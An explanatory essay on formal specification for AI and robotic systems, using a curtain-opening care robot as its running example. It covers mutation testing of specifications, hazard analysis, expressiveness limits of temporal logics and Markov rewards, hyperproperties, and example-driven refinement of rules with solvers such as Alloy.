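| Eth2.0, for the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | One method left part of its output open. | Sanity checker |
| QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on blocks | 3 | The rules allowed attackers too little in one respect and too much in another, and left a function for creating blocks too open. | Small proofs |
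| DVT, for groups of Ethereum validators | 1 | The rules didn't properly specify which signed statements an attacker could create. | Mutation |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | A server could return an error for every request. | Mutation |

In all five cases that began with the sanity checker, the program itself appeared to be correct, but a later change could have introduced a serious error without making the proof fail.

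The errors in the QBFT specification were in its assumptions about attackers, who should be able to do anything except break the cryptography. The specification didn't let attackers copy certain signed approvals from some kinds of message, although a real attacker could. It also let them attach honest participants' approvals to a proposal without having received those approvals. These errors hid each other. When the team removed the unrealistic restriction, the safety proof failed, and they constructed an attack that broke the main safety property.

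Across all the specifications, 61 mutations survived, and the team judged 13 of them to be false alarms. However, 36 of the survivors came from the examples with planted errors. All 13 false alarms were among the 25 survivors from real systems, so the method was less precise there than it was overall. Three more of those 25 pointed to parts of the QBFT specification that nothing else used. Several false alarms were still useful because they showed that the QBFT proof would succeed even with no attackers, which led the team to ask whether the specification restricted attackers too much.

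The mutation runs for the real systems took between about 4 minutes and just over 3 hours on a cluster of 21 servers. Writing a full set of small proofs took up to several days for the largest systems.

Mutation can find a gap only where the program behaves better than its specification requires. If the robot itself opens the curtain for under-dressed users, it breaks the "if and only if" version of the request rule, and IronSpec discards that mutation. So this method won't find a harm that both the people who built the robot and the people who wrote its rules overlooked.

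Other evidence also suggests that published specifications often leave too much open. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* uses property-based testing, an older technique that tests a claim on many generated examples. According to the paper's announcement, the method flagged about 10 per cent of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak. Like a surviving mutation, a flag is only a hint of a problem, so the share with real errors may be lower.

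### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

QBFT's specification at least included the attackers, so somebody could examine them. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when an assumption is unstated. They spent more than eight months searching for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs.

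They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that keep the copies in agreement, which were the main subject of the proofs. For comparison, bug reports from a single year listed 12 protocol bugs in four widely used systems without such proofs. Three of the 16 were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The other 11 affected what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Each came from an assumption that turned out to be false:

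- Verdi assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece. If only part of it arrived, the server crashed.
- Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or repeat them. One lost update could also stop users from seeing later ones.
- Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.
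- A verified function in Verdi ran out of memory if a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof took no account of memory limits.

Nine of these 11 bugs made servers crash or stop responding. The curtain rules also rely on an unwritten assumption of this kind, that each request arrives only once. If the network delivers a dressed user's only request twice, ten minutes apart, the robot counts two requests. The delay rule can then make it miss the support rule's deadline, just as if the user had asked twice.

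Mutation could have exposed one of the two errors in the specifications, which was a gap. IronFleet's program recognised repeated requests and carried out each one only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch this off, and the proof still succeeded. They also proved from the specification alone that a counter could reach any value after a single operation. They then built a tool that makes such changes at random. It exposed the gap after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function it changed.

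IronFleet's developers didn't consider this an error. They said they had known that the specification left it out, and that their definition of correctness didn't include it. They then added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues reply that applications generally expect each request to take effect once and would give wrong results otherwise. Either way, people who relied on the proof could easily have believed that it guaranteed more than it did.

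A study of three research prototypes can't establish how often verified systems have such bugs, and Fonseca and colleagues may have missed some. But the study gives a strong reason to look for errors where a proof depends on things outside it. The components with the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so testing them thoroughly is practical. The study's test tools can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

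### Where a list of harms can come from

Before anyone builds a system, safety engineers use hazard analysis to find out how it could cause harm. In one approach, they describe the system as a set of controllers that give commands, then look for commands that are dangerous in some circumstances. *Generating Executable Software Requirements* gives the example of a train operator who commands the doors to open while the train is moving. A description of such a case identifies the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context.

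This structure lets analysts work through the possibilities systematically. For the curtain, they might consider two facts about the context and ask, for each combination, whether opening the curtain or keeping it shut could cause harm:

| Context | Could opening it cause harm? | Could keeping it shut cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed, no support call | No | No |
| Dressed, support call waiting | No | Yes, because help may come late |
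| Under-dressed, no support call | Yes, because people may see the user | No |
| Under-dressed, support call waiting | Yes | Yes |

A program can generate the rows, but people have to fill in the answers. Each "yes" is added to the list of harms for the insufficiency check. In the last row, both choices can cause harm, so a rule about the curtain alone is not enough. The people writing the specification have to decide which harm is worse or give the robot another option, such as covering the user with a blanket first.

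The same source lists ways control can fail, including inaccurate measurements, late feedback, conflicting commands and missing communication with another controller. These prompt analysts to question assumptions they might otherwise overlook. Late feedback, for example, could mean that the sensor takes two minutes to register that a user has started to undress.

The table is complete only for the commands and circumstances that somebody has listed. Suppose a user keeps medicine on the windowsill and sunlight spoils it. If the trace doesn't record where the medicine is, opening the curtain looks the same whether or not it does harm. Adding the medicine to the context would expose the problem, but somebody has to think of it first. Each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows, so ten facts give 1,024 contexts and 2,048 questions. Analysts therefore have to leave out most possible facts.

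Some harms build up from actions that are harmless one at a time. A single offer to open the curtain is fine in every row of such a table, and the problem appears only after the tenth offer. Analysts can add "the robot has made several offers today" to the context, but the method doesn't prompt them to do so. The method also needs a list of commands. The curtain robot has a short list, but a software agent that can write and run programs may have no fixed list, so its analysts would have to list harmful effects instead.

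Another limit is that analysts can list only the harms they know about. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who didn't write a specification should write the tests for it. When they found a bug in one system, they also looked for it in the others. People who write safety rules can do the same with incident reports from similar robots or agents. Once a harm is on the list, a solver can check every existing rule set against it without further work from the analysts.

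Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many harms they have both missed, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose one team lists 20 harms, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the harms on the first team's list. If it also found about half of all harms, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so both teams missed about five. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every harm is equally easy to find. But people with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher.

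## Expressiveness: whether the language can state the requirement

A solver can check a listed harm only if somebody can write it as a formula, and every rule language has some requirements it can't express. Rule writers can check for this limit before they spend days on a formula by describing two behaviours, one that the requirement should permit and one that it should forbid. If no formula in the language permits the first and forbids the second, the language can't state the requirement.

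Suppose an agent may transfer money only after someone has approved the transfer. In one trace, a manager approves a £500 transfer and the agent then requests it. In another, the agent makes the same request without an approval. A permission check that reads only the current request gets the same input in both traces, so any rule written in its language must allow both requests or deny both. To state the requirement, the language needs a way to refer to earlier events.

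A formula states the requirement only if it is true on every trace that meets the requirement and false on every trace that violates it. Distinguishing one compliant trace from one violating trace is not enough, because the formula might rely on a difference in the time of day and fail on another pair. To show that no formula can state the requirement, it is enough to find, for each formula, a compliant trace and a violating trace that it does not distinguish. Different formulas may need different pairs.

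### Safety and liveness

Some requirements cannot be checked using only finite records. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes two basic kinds of requirement on infinite traces. If a trace violates a safety property, some finite beginning of that trace already makes the violation unavoidable. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies the property, so a finite record can never show a violation.

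The request rule for the curtain is a safety property, because once 30 minutes have passed with the curtain shut, nothing the robot does later can undo the violation. "The robot eventually opens the curtain" is a liveness property, because the robot may still open the curtain no matter how long it has been shut.

No runtime monitor can reliably detect a breach of that second rule. If the curtain stays shut forever, the monitor would have to raise its alarm at some minute *n*. But in another trace, identical up to minute *n*, the robot opens the curtain at minute *n* + 1. The monitor has the same record at minute *n* in both traces, so it raises the alarm in both, and the second alarm is false. The usual fix is to add a deadline, which turns the rule into a safety property.

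Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. "The night light stays on until a nurse arrives" means that the robot must not turn off the light before a nurse arrives (safety) and that a nurse must eventually arrive (liveness). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property *P* consists of the traces shared by a safety property *S* and a liveness property *L*. *S* contains every trace whose finite beginnings can all continue into a trace in *P*, and *L* contains every trace that is in *P* or outside *S*.

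- *S* is a safety property. A trace outside *S* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into *P*, so every continuation of that beginning is outside *S* too.
- *L* is a liveness property. If a finite beginning has a continuation in *P*, that continuation is in *L*. If it has none, all its continuations are outside *S* and therefore in *L*.
- *P* is the overlap of *S* and *L*. Every trace in *P* is in both, and a trace in both can't be outside *S*, so it must be in *P*.

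The split helps a team decide who is responsible for what. A shield can keep the night light on, but the robot can't make a nurse arrive, so the part of the rule about the nurse belongs among the assumptions.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that any property is the overlap of two liveness properties, as long as the system has at least two states. This has an awkward consequence for monitors. Consider these two rules:

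- Either the curtain never opens, or from some point on the light stays on forever.
- Either the curtain never opens, or from some point on the light stays off forever.

Whatever the robot has done so far, it can still obey either rule on its own, so a monitor that checks the rules separately will never raise an alarm. But the light can't end up both on and off, so together the rules forbid the robot from ever opening the curtain. If it opens the curtain at minute 3, it is already certain to break at least one rule, and only a check of both rules together can detect this.

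### A requirement that linear temporal logic cannot state

Suppose the robot must check its clothing sensor at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may also check at odd steps if it likes. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that no LTL formula states this. With *p* for a check, a beginner might try:

*p* ∧ G( *p* → X¬*p* ) ∧ G( ¬*p* → X*p* )

This requires checks and pauses to alternate, so it wrongly forbids a robot that checks at every step.

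Wolper's proof uses traces *t*ᵢ, in which the robot checks at every step except step *i* and nothing else happens. The requirement permits *t*ᵢ if *i* is odd and forbids it if *i* is even. The key claim is that a formula with *n* "next" operators has the same truth value on every *t*ᵢ with *i* > *n*.

Every LTL formula can be built from single signals with "not", "and", X and U, so it is enough to show that the claim holds for single signals and that each of these operators preserves it. Removing the first step of *t*ᵢ leaves *t*ᵢ₋₁.

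1. **A single signal.** The signal *p* is true at step 0 of every *t*ᵢ with *i* > 0, and every other signal is false, so the value doesn't depend on *i*.
2. **"Not" and "and".** If the parts have the same value on all these traces, so does the combination.
3. **X*g*.** This is true on *t*ᵢ exactly when *g* is true on *t*ᵢ₋₁. The formula *g* has at most *n* − 1 next operators, and *i* − 1 > *n* − 1, so the claim for *g* gives a constant value.
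4. ***g* U *h*.** This is true on *t*ᵢ if *h* is true there, or if *g* is true there and *g* U *h* is true on *t*ᵢ₋₁. Both *g* and *h* have constant values for *i* > *n*. If *h* is true, the whole formula is always true. If both are false, it is always false. If only *g* is true, the formula has the same value on *t*ᵢ as on *t*ᵢ₋₁, and repeating this step leads down to its value on *t*ₙ, which doesn't depend on *i*.

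Suppose some formula states the requirement, and let *n* be its number of next operators. Choose an odd *i* greater than *n*. The requirement permits *t*ᵢ and forbids *t*ᵢ₊₁, but the formula is either true of both or false of both. So no such formula exists. The same argument works for requirements about every third step, every tenth step, and so on.

An engineer can get around this limit by adding a signal *e* to the model that is true at even steps and false at odd ones. The formula G(*e* → *p*) then states the requirement. The requirements a language can state therefore depend on the signals recorded in the trace as well as on the language's operators.

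*On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic* (Cohen, Perrin and Pin, 1993) gives an algorithm for running the separation test on finite-trace requirements that a finite automaton can recognise. Temporal logic can state such a requirement exactly when the requirement is "aperiodic", meaning that once a block of steps has occurred enough times in a row, one more repetition never changes the verdict. The sensor requirement is not aperiodic, because a trace with *k* checks followed by one missed check is acceptable if *k* is odd and unacceptable if *k* is even, no matter how large *k* is.

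### Deadlines and abilities

If traces record only the order of events, LTL can't distinguish one in which the curtain opens 29 minutes after a dressed user asks for it from one in which it opens after 31 minutes. If every step lasts one minute, LTL formulas can count steps, but this makes them longer, as described earlier. For events that can happen at any moment, specification writers need a real-time logic such as metric temporal logic, whose operators include time limits.

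The model or simulator must then also keep accurate time. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks household robots controlled by language models against temporal-logic rules in simulated homes. It leaves out timed rules because current simulators don't track time and schedule events accurately enough. One of its example rules is that if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off. A robot satisfies this rule whether it turns the stove off after a minute or after an hour.

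LTL also can't state that something must remain possible, such as "the user can always stop the robot". Suppose one robot has a working stop button and another has no button. In some of the first robot's traces, the user presses the button and the robot stops. In others, the user never presses it. The second robot can produce only traces without a press, and the first can produce all of those too. Any LTL rule that holds in every trace of the first robot therefore also holds for the second.

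Computation tree logic (CTL), which Zhan and colleagues also use, can distinguish the two robots because it describes the possible continuations from each moment. In CTL the requirement is AG EF *stopped*, which means that at every moment on every path, some continuation reaches a state where the robot has stopped.

### Requirements that compare several runs

A neighbour can hear the user ask for an open curtain and can see the window. Suppose the neighbour must not be able to work out from this whether the user is dressed. Four traces are enough to show that no rule about single traces states this requirement. In each, the user asks at minute 1:

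| | Curtain opens at minute 3 | Curtain stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| User is dressed | Trace A | Trace B |
| User is under-dressed | Trace C | Trace D |

A robot that produces A and C always opens the curtain, and one that produces B and D never does, so neither reveals anything about the user. A robot that produces A and D does reveal information about the user. A rule that permits the first two robots has to permit all four traces, so it also permits the third robot.

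The request rule and a ban on opening the curtain for an under-dressed user together force the robot to behave like the third robot. Keeping the curtain closed hides the user's body but reveals that the user is under-dressed. The checks for conflicts and for listed harms can't find this problem if they evaluate one trace at a time.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by the set of all its traces. Every secrecy policy they examined was a hyperproperty that could not be expressed as an ordinary property. The same is true of some performance targets. "The average wait in each run is below one second" can be checked on each run separately, but "the average wait over all runs is below one second" cannot, because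 a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

HyperLTL, which extends LTL with names for whole traces, can state many such requirements. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives several secrecy formulas, one of which can be adapted to the curtain. With *r* for a request and *o* for an open curtain:

∀π ∀π′ ( G( *r*(π) ↔ *r*(π′) ) → G( *o*(π) ↔ *o*(π′) ) )

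The symbols π and π′ stand for any two traces of the same robot. If the requests match at every step, the curtain's state must match too. Clothing doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't affect what the neighbour sees.

If a robot obeys an ordinary rule in all its traces, it still obeys that rule after an engineer removes some of them. A hyperproperty such as secrecy can fail after the same kind of change. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the program meets the policy that they must not depend on it. A version that always outputs the secret bit has only behaviours that the original allowed, but it reveals the secret.

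A shield can cause a leak of this kind because it removes behaviours. If the robot decides at random whether to open the curtain, regardless of how the user is dressed, the neighbour learns nothing. If a shield then blocks every opening for an under-dressed user, an open curtain shows that the user is dressed, and a curtain that stays shut after several requests suggests that the user is under-dressed.

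### Harm compared with doing nothing

Two robots may have the same possible traces even though one drops a cup once in a thousand days and the other drops one every second day. Unless the states record probabilities, a specification can distinguish these robots only if its language can express probabilities. A rule in such a language might be that the chance of dropping a cup on any day is at most 0.1 per cent.

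A fixed limit on the probability of harm does not account for the risk a person would face without the system. Suppose a robot helps people to stand up, and 5 per cent of attempts end in a fall. The robot halves the risk for someone who would fall 10 per cent of the time without help, but makes a fall five times as likely for someone who would fall 1 per cent of the time. A limit on the probability of a fall either permits both cases or rules out both.

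Ammann wants specifications to cover such comparisons. Her thesis for ARIA's programme gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual", meaning what would have happened if the system had not acted. One way to write the bound is:

P(fall if the robot helps) − P(fall if the robot does nothing) ≤ δ

With δ = 0, the formula permits the robot to help the first person and forbids it to help the second. But at least one of the probabilities has to come from a model or a trial, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person on the same morning. "Doing nothing" also needs a definition, because a robot that lets go of someone halfway through lifting them can injure them. A robot that never helps anyone always satisfies the bound, so any duty to help needs a separate rule.

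### Requirements that no reward function captures

Developers who train a system by reinforcement learning often express what they want as a reward function instead of a set of rules. A Markov reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, regardless of what happened earlier. The system learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions that policies produce). It proves that each way can define some tasks that no Markov reward function can express. It also provides polynomial-time algorithms that either construct a suitable reward function or determine that none exists.

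One of their examples, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes it, has two states, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each. A household version is a user who wants one bright room and one dark room but doesn't mind which is which. Each morning, chance sends the robot to one of the two rooms, and it opens or shuts the curtain there according to a fixed habit for that room. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for opening and shutting in the left room, and *c* and *d* the rewards for opening and shutting in the right room. If each room is equally likely, the expected reward is proportional to the sum in the last column:

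| Habit in left room | Habit in right room | Acceptable? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Shut | Yes | *a* + *d* |
| Shut | Open | Yes | *b* + *c* |
| Open | Open | No | *a* + *c* |
| Shut | Shut | No | *b* + *d* |

The rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. LTL can state this requirement: the robot either always opens the left curtain and shuts the right, or always does the reverse.

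In another example, two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, so every reward function gives them the same score. A robot that never enters the kitchen, for instance, receives the same reward whether or not it would respond properly to a fire there. Ordinary rules about traces can't distinguish the two policies either, because both produce the same traces.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single Markov reward function can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking amounts to ranking them by a weighted sum of those rewards. Such a function therefore cannot express the goal of being as useful as possible once a safety score reaches a threshold, which many safety engineers would find natural.

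For example, suppose the threshold is 90. Only usefulness counts among policies that reach it, and only safety counts among those that miss it. Let *w* be the weight on safety and *u* the weight on usefulness, both positive.

- A policy with safety 91 and usefulness 50 should beat one with safety 99 and usefulness 49, so *u* > 8*w*.
- A policy with safety 81 and usefulness 0 should beat one with safety 80 and usefulness 100, so *w* > 100*u*.

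Together these give *u* > 800*u*, which is impossible for a positive weight. Skalse and Abate also show that Markov rewards can't generally express aversion to risk, such as preferring a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. They also typically can't express requirements about abilities, such as always being able to return to the starting state.

How serious these limits are depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate note that if a task is just one desired policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward function makes that policy the best one. The developer of the curtain robot could decide, for example, that the left room is the bright one. But Skalse and Abate argue that the whole ranking matters, because training in complicated environments rarely finds the best policy, and a reward function that ranks the other policies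 wrongly may favour a bad one. The threshold example matters for this reason, since training might well find a policy that falls short of 90.

Giving the reward function a memory removes some of the limits. A "reward machine" can switch between reward functions depending on what has happened so far. In the two-room example, it could record what the robot last did in the other room and reward the robot for doing the opposite. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares such methods by the rankings of policies they can produce. It shows that reward machines can produce every ranking that Markov rewards can, because a reward machine that never switches is an ordinary Markov reward function.

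### What a richer language costs

Rules written in more expressive languages are often harder to check. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, according to Wolper, Finkbeiner, and Finkbeiner and Hahn's *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016).

| Language | Example of what it can state | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | Every request leads to an opening. | PSPACE-complete |
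| LTL with grammar operators | The robot checks its sensor at every second step. | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL with quantified signals | The robot checks its sensor at every second step. | Nonelementary |
| HyperLTL, "for all" only | Any two runs with the same requests look the same to a neighbour. | PSPACE-complete |
| HyperLTL, "there exists" then "for all" | Some run has the earliest opening of all runs. | EXPSPACE-complete |
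| HyperLTL, "for all" then "there exists" | Every run has a matching run in which the secret is different. | Undecidable |

"Nonelementary" means that no fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of *n*, bounds the running time. The second and third rows show that the way a language is extended can affect the difficulty of checking more than what the extension lets it state. Quantified signals let a formula introduce its own helper signal, like the signal *e* for even steps. Wolper's grammar operators describe a repeating pattern of steps, such as "check, anything, check, anything". They can state the same requirement and, in the worst case, are no harder to check than plain LTL.

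The order of the quantifiers in a HyperLTL formula affects whether a solver can always determine if some set of traces satisfies it. If the "there exist" quantifiers come before the "for all" quantifiers, the solver needs to consider only the traces introduced by the first part, and can write out every way to assign them to the variables in the second. Three traces and four variables give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so the formula grows quickly but stays finite. If the order is reversed, every trace can require another one, and the solver may never finish. *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable* (2023) determines exactly how hard the full problem is. It is far harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no program can solve in every case.

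Checking a finished system against the rules is easier than checking the rules alone. Finkbeiner explains that a model checker can always decide whether a finite model satisfies a HyperLTL formula. For "any two runs" requirements, it can examine two copies of the model side by side, so a robot with 1,000 states gives up to a million pairs of states. Each switch between "for all" and "there exists" makes the worst case exponentially harder. A team may therefore be able to prove that a particular robot does not leak a secret, even if no program can decide in general whether rules of that form are satisfiable.

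These drawbacks are a good reason to start with a small language. Zhan and colleagues sort the household rules in their tests into two classes: states that must never occur, such as liquid near electronics, and events that must happen in a certain order. They had already excluded timed rules, so their tests don't show that two classes are enough for a real home. Small languages also make some checks possible. Feng and colleagues could search for situational conflicts with ordinary solver queries only because every duty in their language covers one unbroken stretch of time. Specification writers can keep most rules in such a language and state the few that don't fit, such as a secrecy requirement, in a richer one with its own check.

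### The measurements behind the words

Any temporal logic can state the formula G ¬*harm*, but the formula is useless until someone decides how the system will detect harm. Zhan and colleagues do not address this step because their simulator already records facts such as whether the oven is on or a paper towel is near it. A robot in a real home needs a sensor or a trained model to supply each fact.

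A proof shows that the robot keeps the curtain shut whenever the sensor reports an under-dressed user. The requirement is that the curtain stay shut whenever the user *is* under-dressed, which follows only if the sensor never reports an under-dressed user as dressed. If the sensor makes that mistake 2 per cent of the time, and the user asks for the curtain to be opened three times a week while under-dressed, the robot will open it for about three of those 156 requests a year without breaking its formal rules.

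A robot's written plan can also leave out details that a safety rule depends on. These include the physical positions in some of Zhan and colleagues' rules, such as a phone lying close to water. In their tests, 89.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's plans passed the safety check, but only 67.3 per cent of its simulated runs did. The missing detail explains only part of the difference, because the two tests used different sets of tasks and a robot can carry out a safe plan badly.

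If the specification's vocabulary lacks a term that the requirement needs, a stronger logic can't supply it. The only remedy is to record more information, and for some words, such as "misleading", it is unclear what to measure. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with a false date, and a check that examines only the photograph can't distinguish this post from an honest one.

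### Whether proofs can protect against physical harm

Some critics of formal verification build a wider argument on this gap. They object to plans, such as the one by Dalrymple and colleagues, to prove AI systems safe relative to a model of the world. Their argument has five premises:

1. Proofs apply to symbols and models, and never directly to the physical world.
2. The most serious threats from AI, such as new pathogens and mass disinformation, involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely.
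3. Even a precise model would need measurements of its starting conditions that nobody can collect.
4. AI may soon find proofs much faster, but the hard part is building the models and specifications, and help with that will come too late.
5. A person who receives a proof can't tell whether it describes the machine in front of them without inspecting that machine closely and repeatedly.

They conclude that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against these threats in the near future but will remain useful for finding errors in software.

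Supporters accept the first premise but reply that a model doesn't have to be precise if it is a sound over-approximation, meaning it includes everything that can really happen and possibly more. If a proof shows that every behaviour in such a model obeys the rules, then the real system obeys them too. For example, a model in which users take anywhere from 0 to 90 minutes to change clothes covers someone who takes 12 minutes, without having to predict that time. Supporters answer the third premise the same way, because the model can start from a range of conditions instead of an exact measurement.

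Supporters would also add a runtime monitor that compares the model with what actually happens and switches to a cautious backup if they differ. Contrary to what some sceptics argue, a real guarantee would not make the monitor pointless, because the guarantee holds only if the model is sound, and the monitor tests that condition. But the monitor can detect a mismatch only once it occurs, so the backup needs enough time to act.

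Supporters say that critics have chosen a harder problem than necessary, because preventing a DNA synthesis machine from making a pathogen doesn't require a simulation of the human body. The machine could accept only sequences that a biosafety board has approved, and the proof would have to show only that it makes nothing else. The board would then judge what is harmful, so the formula wouldn't have to define harm, but the machine would also reject harmless sequences that the board hasn't yet examined. Supporters concede that their approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify what is safe.

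Their answers to the last two premises are less complete. They expect AI assistants to draft models and suggest counterexamples for people to review, much as they already help programmers. But faster drafting doesn't show that a model includes everything that can really happen, which is an empirical question. Cryptographic signatures can link a proof to a particular program, and tamper-resistant hardware can link the program to a machine, but users still have to trust the hardware.

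The disagreement is about whether a model can be sound and still narrow enough to prove anything useful. A model that allows anything to happen is sound, but no interesting rule holds in it. Engineers can often set narrow and reliable limits for software or for a machine that accepts only listed inputs. Nobody knows how to do this for the ways a conversation might influence a person, so the critics are right about harms that depend on human judgement. They overstate their case where a dangerous action has to pass through a narrow interface that a simple rule can control, such as the input of a DNA synthesis machine.

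## Examples and comparisons, and how well people judge them

People often write a formula that differs from what they meant, even in a language that could express their meaning. A check against a list of harms finds the mistake only if the list includes the relevant harm. A tool can also generate a concrete trace from the rules alone, and a person can then judge whether that behaviour is acceptable without knowing beforehand what might be wrong.

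The simplest thing to ask a solver for is a trace that the rules permit. It may return a day on which nothing happens, so the person running it adds a fact, such as a request from a dressed user. If the request rule is the only rule, the solver might then return a trace in which the curtain opens at minute 3 and closes at minute 4. A nurse who sees this may realise that the specification sets no minimum time for the curtain to stay open.

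A forbidden trace that breaks only one rule can show that the rule is too strict. To generate one, the tool negates that rule and keeps all the others, which is the same query as in the redundancy check. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, generated examples this way for an experiment. They decided against negating the whole set of rules at once, because the solver could then return a trace that breaks several rules and distracts from the one that matters.

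Suppose the specification consists of the signal rule and the follow-through rule, which allows 20 minutes. Reversing the follow-through rule gives traces in which the robot signals to a dressed user but opens the curtain too late or not at all. If the tool also minimizes the delay on a whole-minute clock, the curtain opens at minute 21. A person who finds that delay acceptable learns that the 20-minute limit is too tight.

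### Separating a 20-minute limit from a 30-minute limit

If the authors have two versions of a rule, they can ask for a distinguishing trace, which one version permits and the other forbids. Suppose they can't decide whether the request rule should allow 20 minutes or 30. Let *x* be the number of minutes from a dressed user's request to the first opening of the curtain. The solver runs two queries:

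- Permitted by the 20-minute version only: *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 20 and *x* > 30. No number satisfies this.
- Permitted by the 30-minute version only: *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 30 and *x* > 20. One solution is *x* = 25.

The first result means that the 20-minute version is stricter everywhere. The second gives a trace that distinguishes the two versions, in which a dressed user asks at minute 0, stays dressed, and the curtain opens at minute 25. The authors can discard the 20-minute version if they accept this trace, or the 30-minute version if they reject it. If neither query had a solution, the two versions would be equivalent and there would be no trace to ask the authors about.

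The answer doesn't confirm the remaining version, because somebody who accepts a wait of 25 minutes might also accept 45. It also doesn't establish the exact limit, but if the candidates are the whole numbers from 20 to 30, each answer can rule out about half of them, so four questions are enough.

The rest of the trace must not give people a separate reason to reject it. Suppose the solver returned a trace in which the user begins to change clothes at minute 22 and the curtain opens at minute 25. A nurse might reject it to protect the user's privacy, and the tool would wrongly discard the 30-minute limit.

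### Examples of limited size in Alloy

A model finder is a program that searches for examples satisfying a set of constraints. One of the best known is Alloy, a specification language with its own analyser. Users describe kinds of objects and the relations between them, then ask for an example or for a counterexample to a claim.

*Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) gives an example of a building with a secure laboratory. Each key opens one room, and each room has at least one key. The access policy is that every employee owns a key to some room other than the laboratory. The question is whether this guarantees that only researchers can enter the laboratory. It doesn't, because an employee can own a laboratory key as well as a key to another room.

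Before the search, the user limits the number of objects of each kind. This limit, called the scope, lets Alloy replace the relations with a finite list of yes-or-no variables, such as "person 1 owns key 2". Alloy then passes the problem to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula of such variables can be true. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026) describes this approach. Ownership needs four variables for two people and two keys, and 100 for ten of each.

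The choice of scope can change the result. With up to two rooms, two people and two keys, Alloy finds the employee with both keys. With a scope of one, it finds no counterexample:

1. The only room is the laboratory.
2. The only key must open it, since every room has a key.
3. No ordinary key exists, so no employee can meet the policy, and the building has no employees.
4. Nobody except a researcher can enter the laboratory.

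"No counterexample found" therefore means that any counterexample needs more objects than the scope allows. The claim may be valid, but the search doesn't guarantee it (*Using Alloy to model-check visual design notations*, 2008). For the curtain rules, a search limited to one request per trace would miss every fault that needs two, such as a second request that extends the ban on opening. Feng and colleagues' solver doesn't limit the number of events, so its "unsatisfiable" result covers traces of every size, but the solver may run forever. A search within a fixed scope always ends if it has enough time and memory.

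### Choosing among several versions

Cunha and Macedo list four ways to repair the failed laboratory policy, all of which keep employees out of the laboratory. Two test cases are enough to tell the four apart. In case A, an employee owns no key. In case B, an employee owns a key to an ordinary room, and a researcher has no key to the laboratory.

| Repair | Permits case A? | Permits case B? |
|---|---|---|
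| Every employee owns an ordinary key and no laboratory key. | No | Yes |
| Employees may own keys, but none that opens the laboratory. | Yes | Yes |
| Employees own no keys. | Yes | No |
| Every employee owns an ordinary key, and the people with laboratory keys are exactly the researchers. | No | No |

A security manager who can't read Alloy can judge both cases, and those two answers are enough to choose one repair. Cunha and Macedo prove that telling *N* different specifications apart takes at least log₂ *N* cases and at most *N* − 1. Their tool generates all the cases at once, so an expert can judge them in one sitting.

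Using the smallest possible set of cases can hide the fact that none of the repairs is right. With four repairs and two cases, every pair of answers matches some repair, even if the manager would dislike all four. A third case allows eight combinations of answers, at least four of which match no repair, so the manager's answers could show that the right policy isn't on the list.

The program in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) generates its own candidates by enumerating all the temporal formulas up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far. It compares its current best guess with another candidate, shows the user a trace that satisfies only one of them, and discards every formula that contradicts the user's answer.

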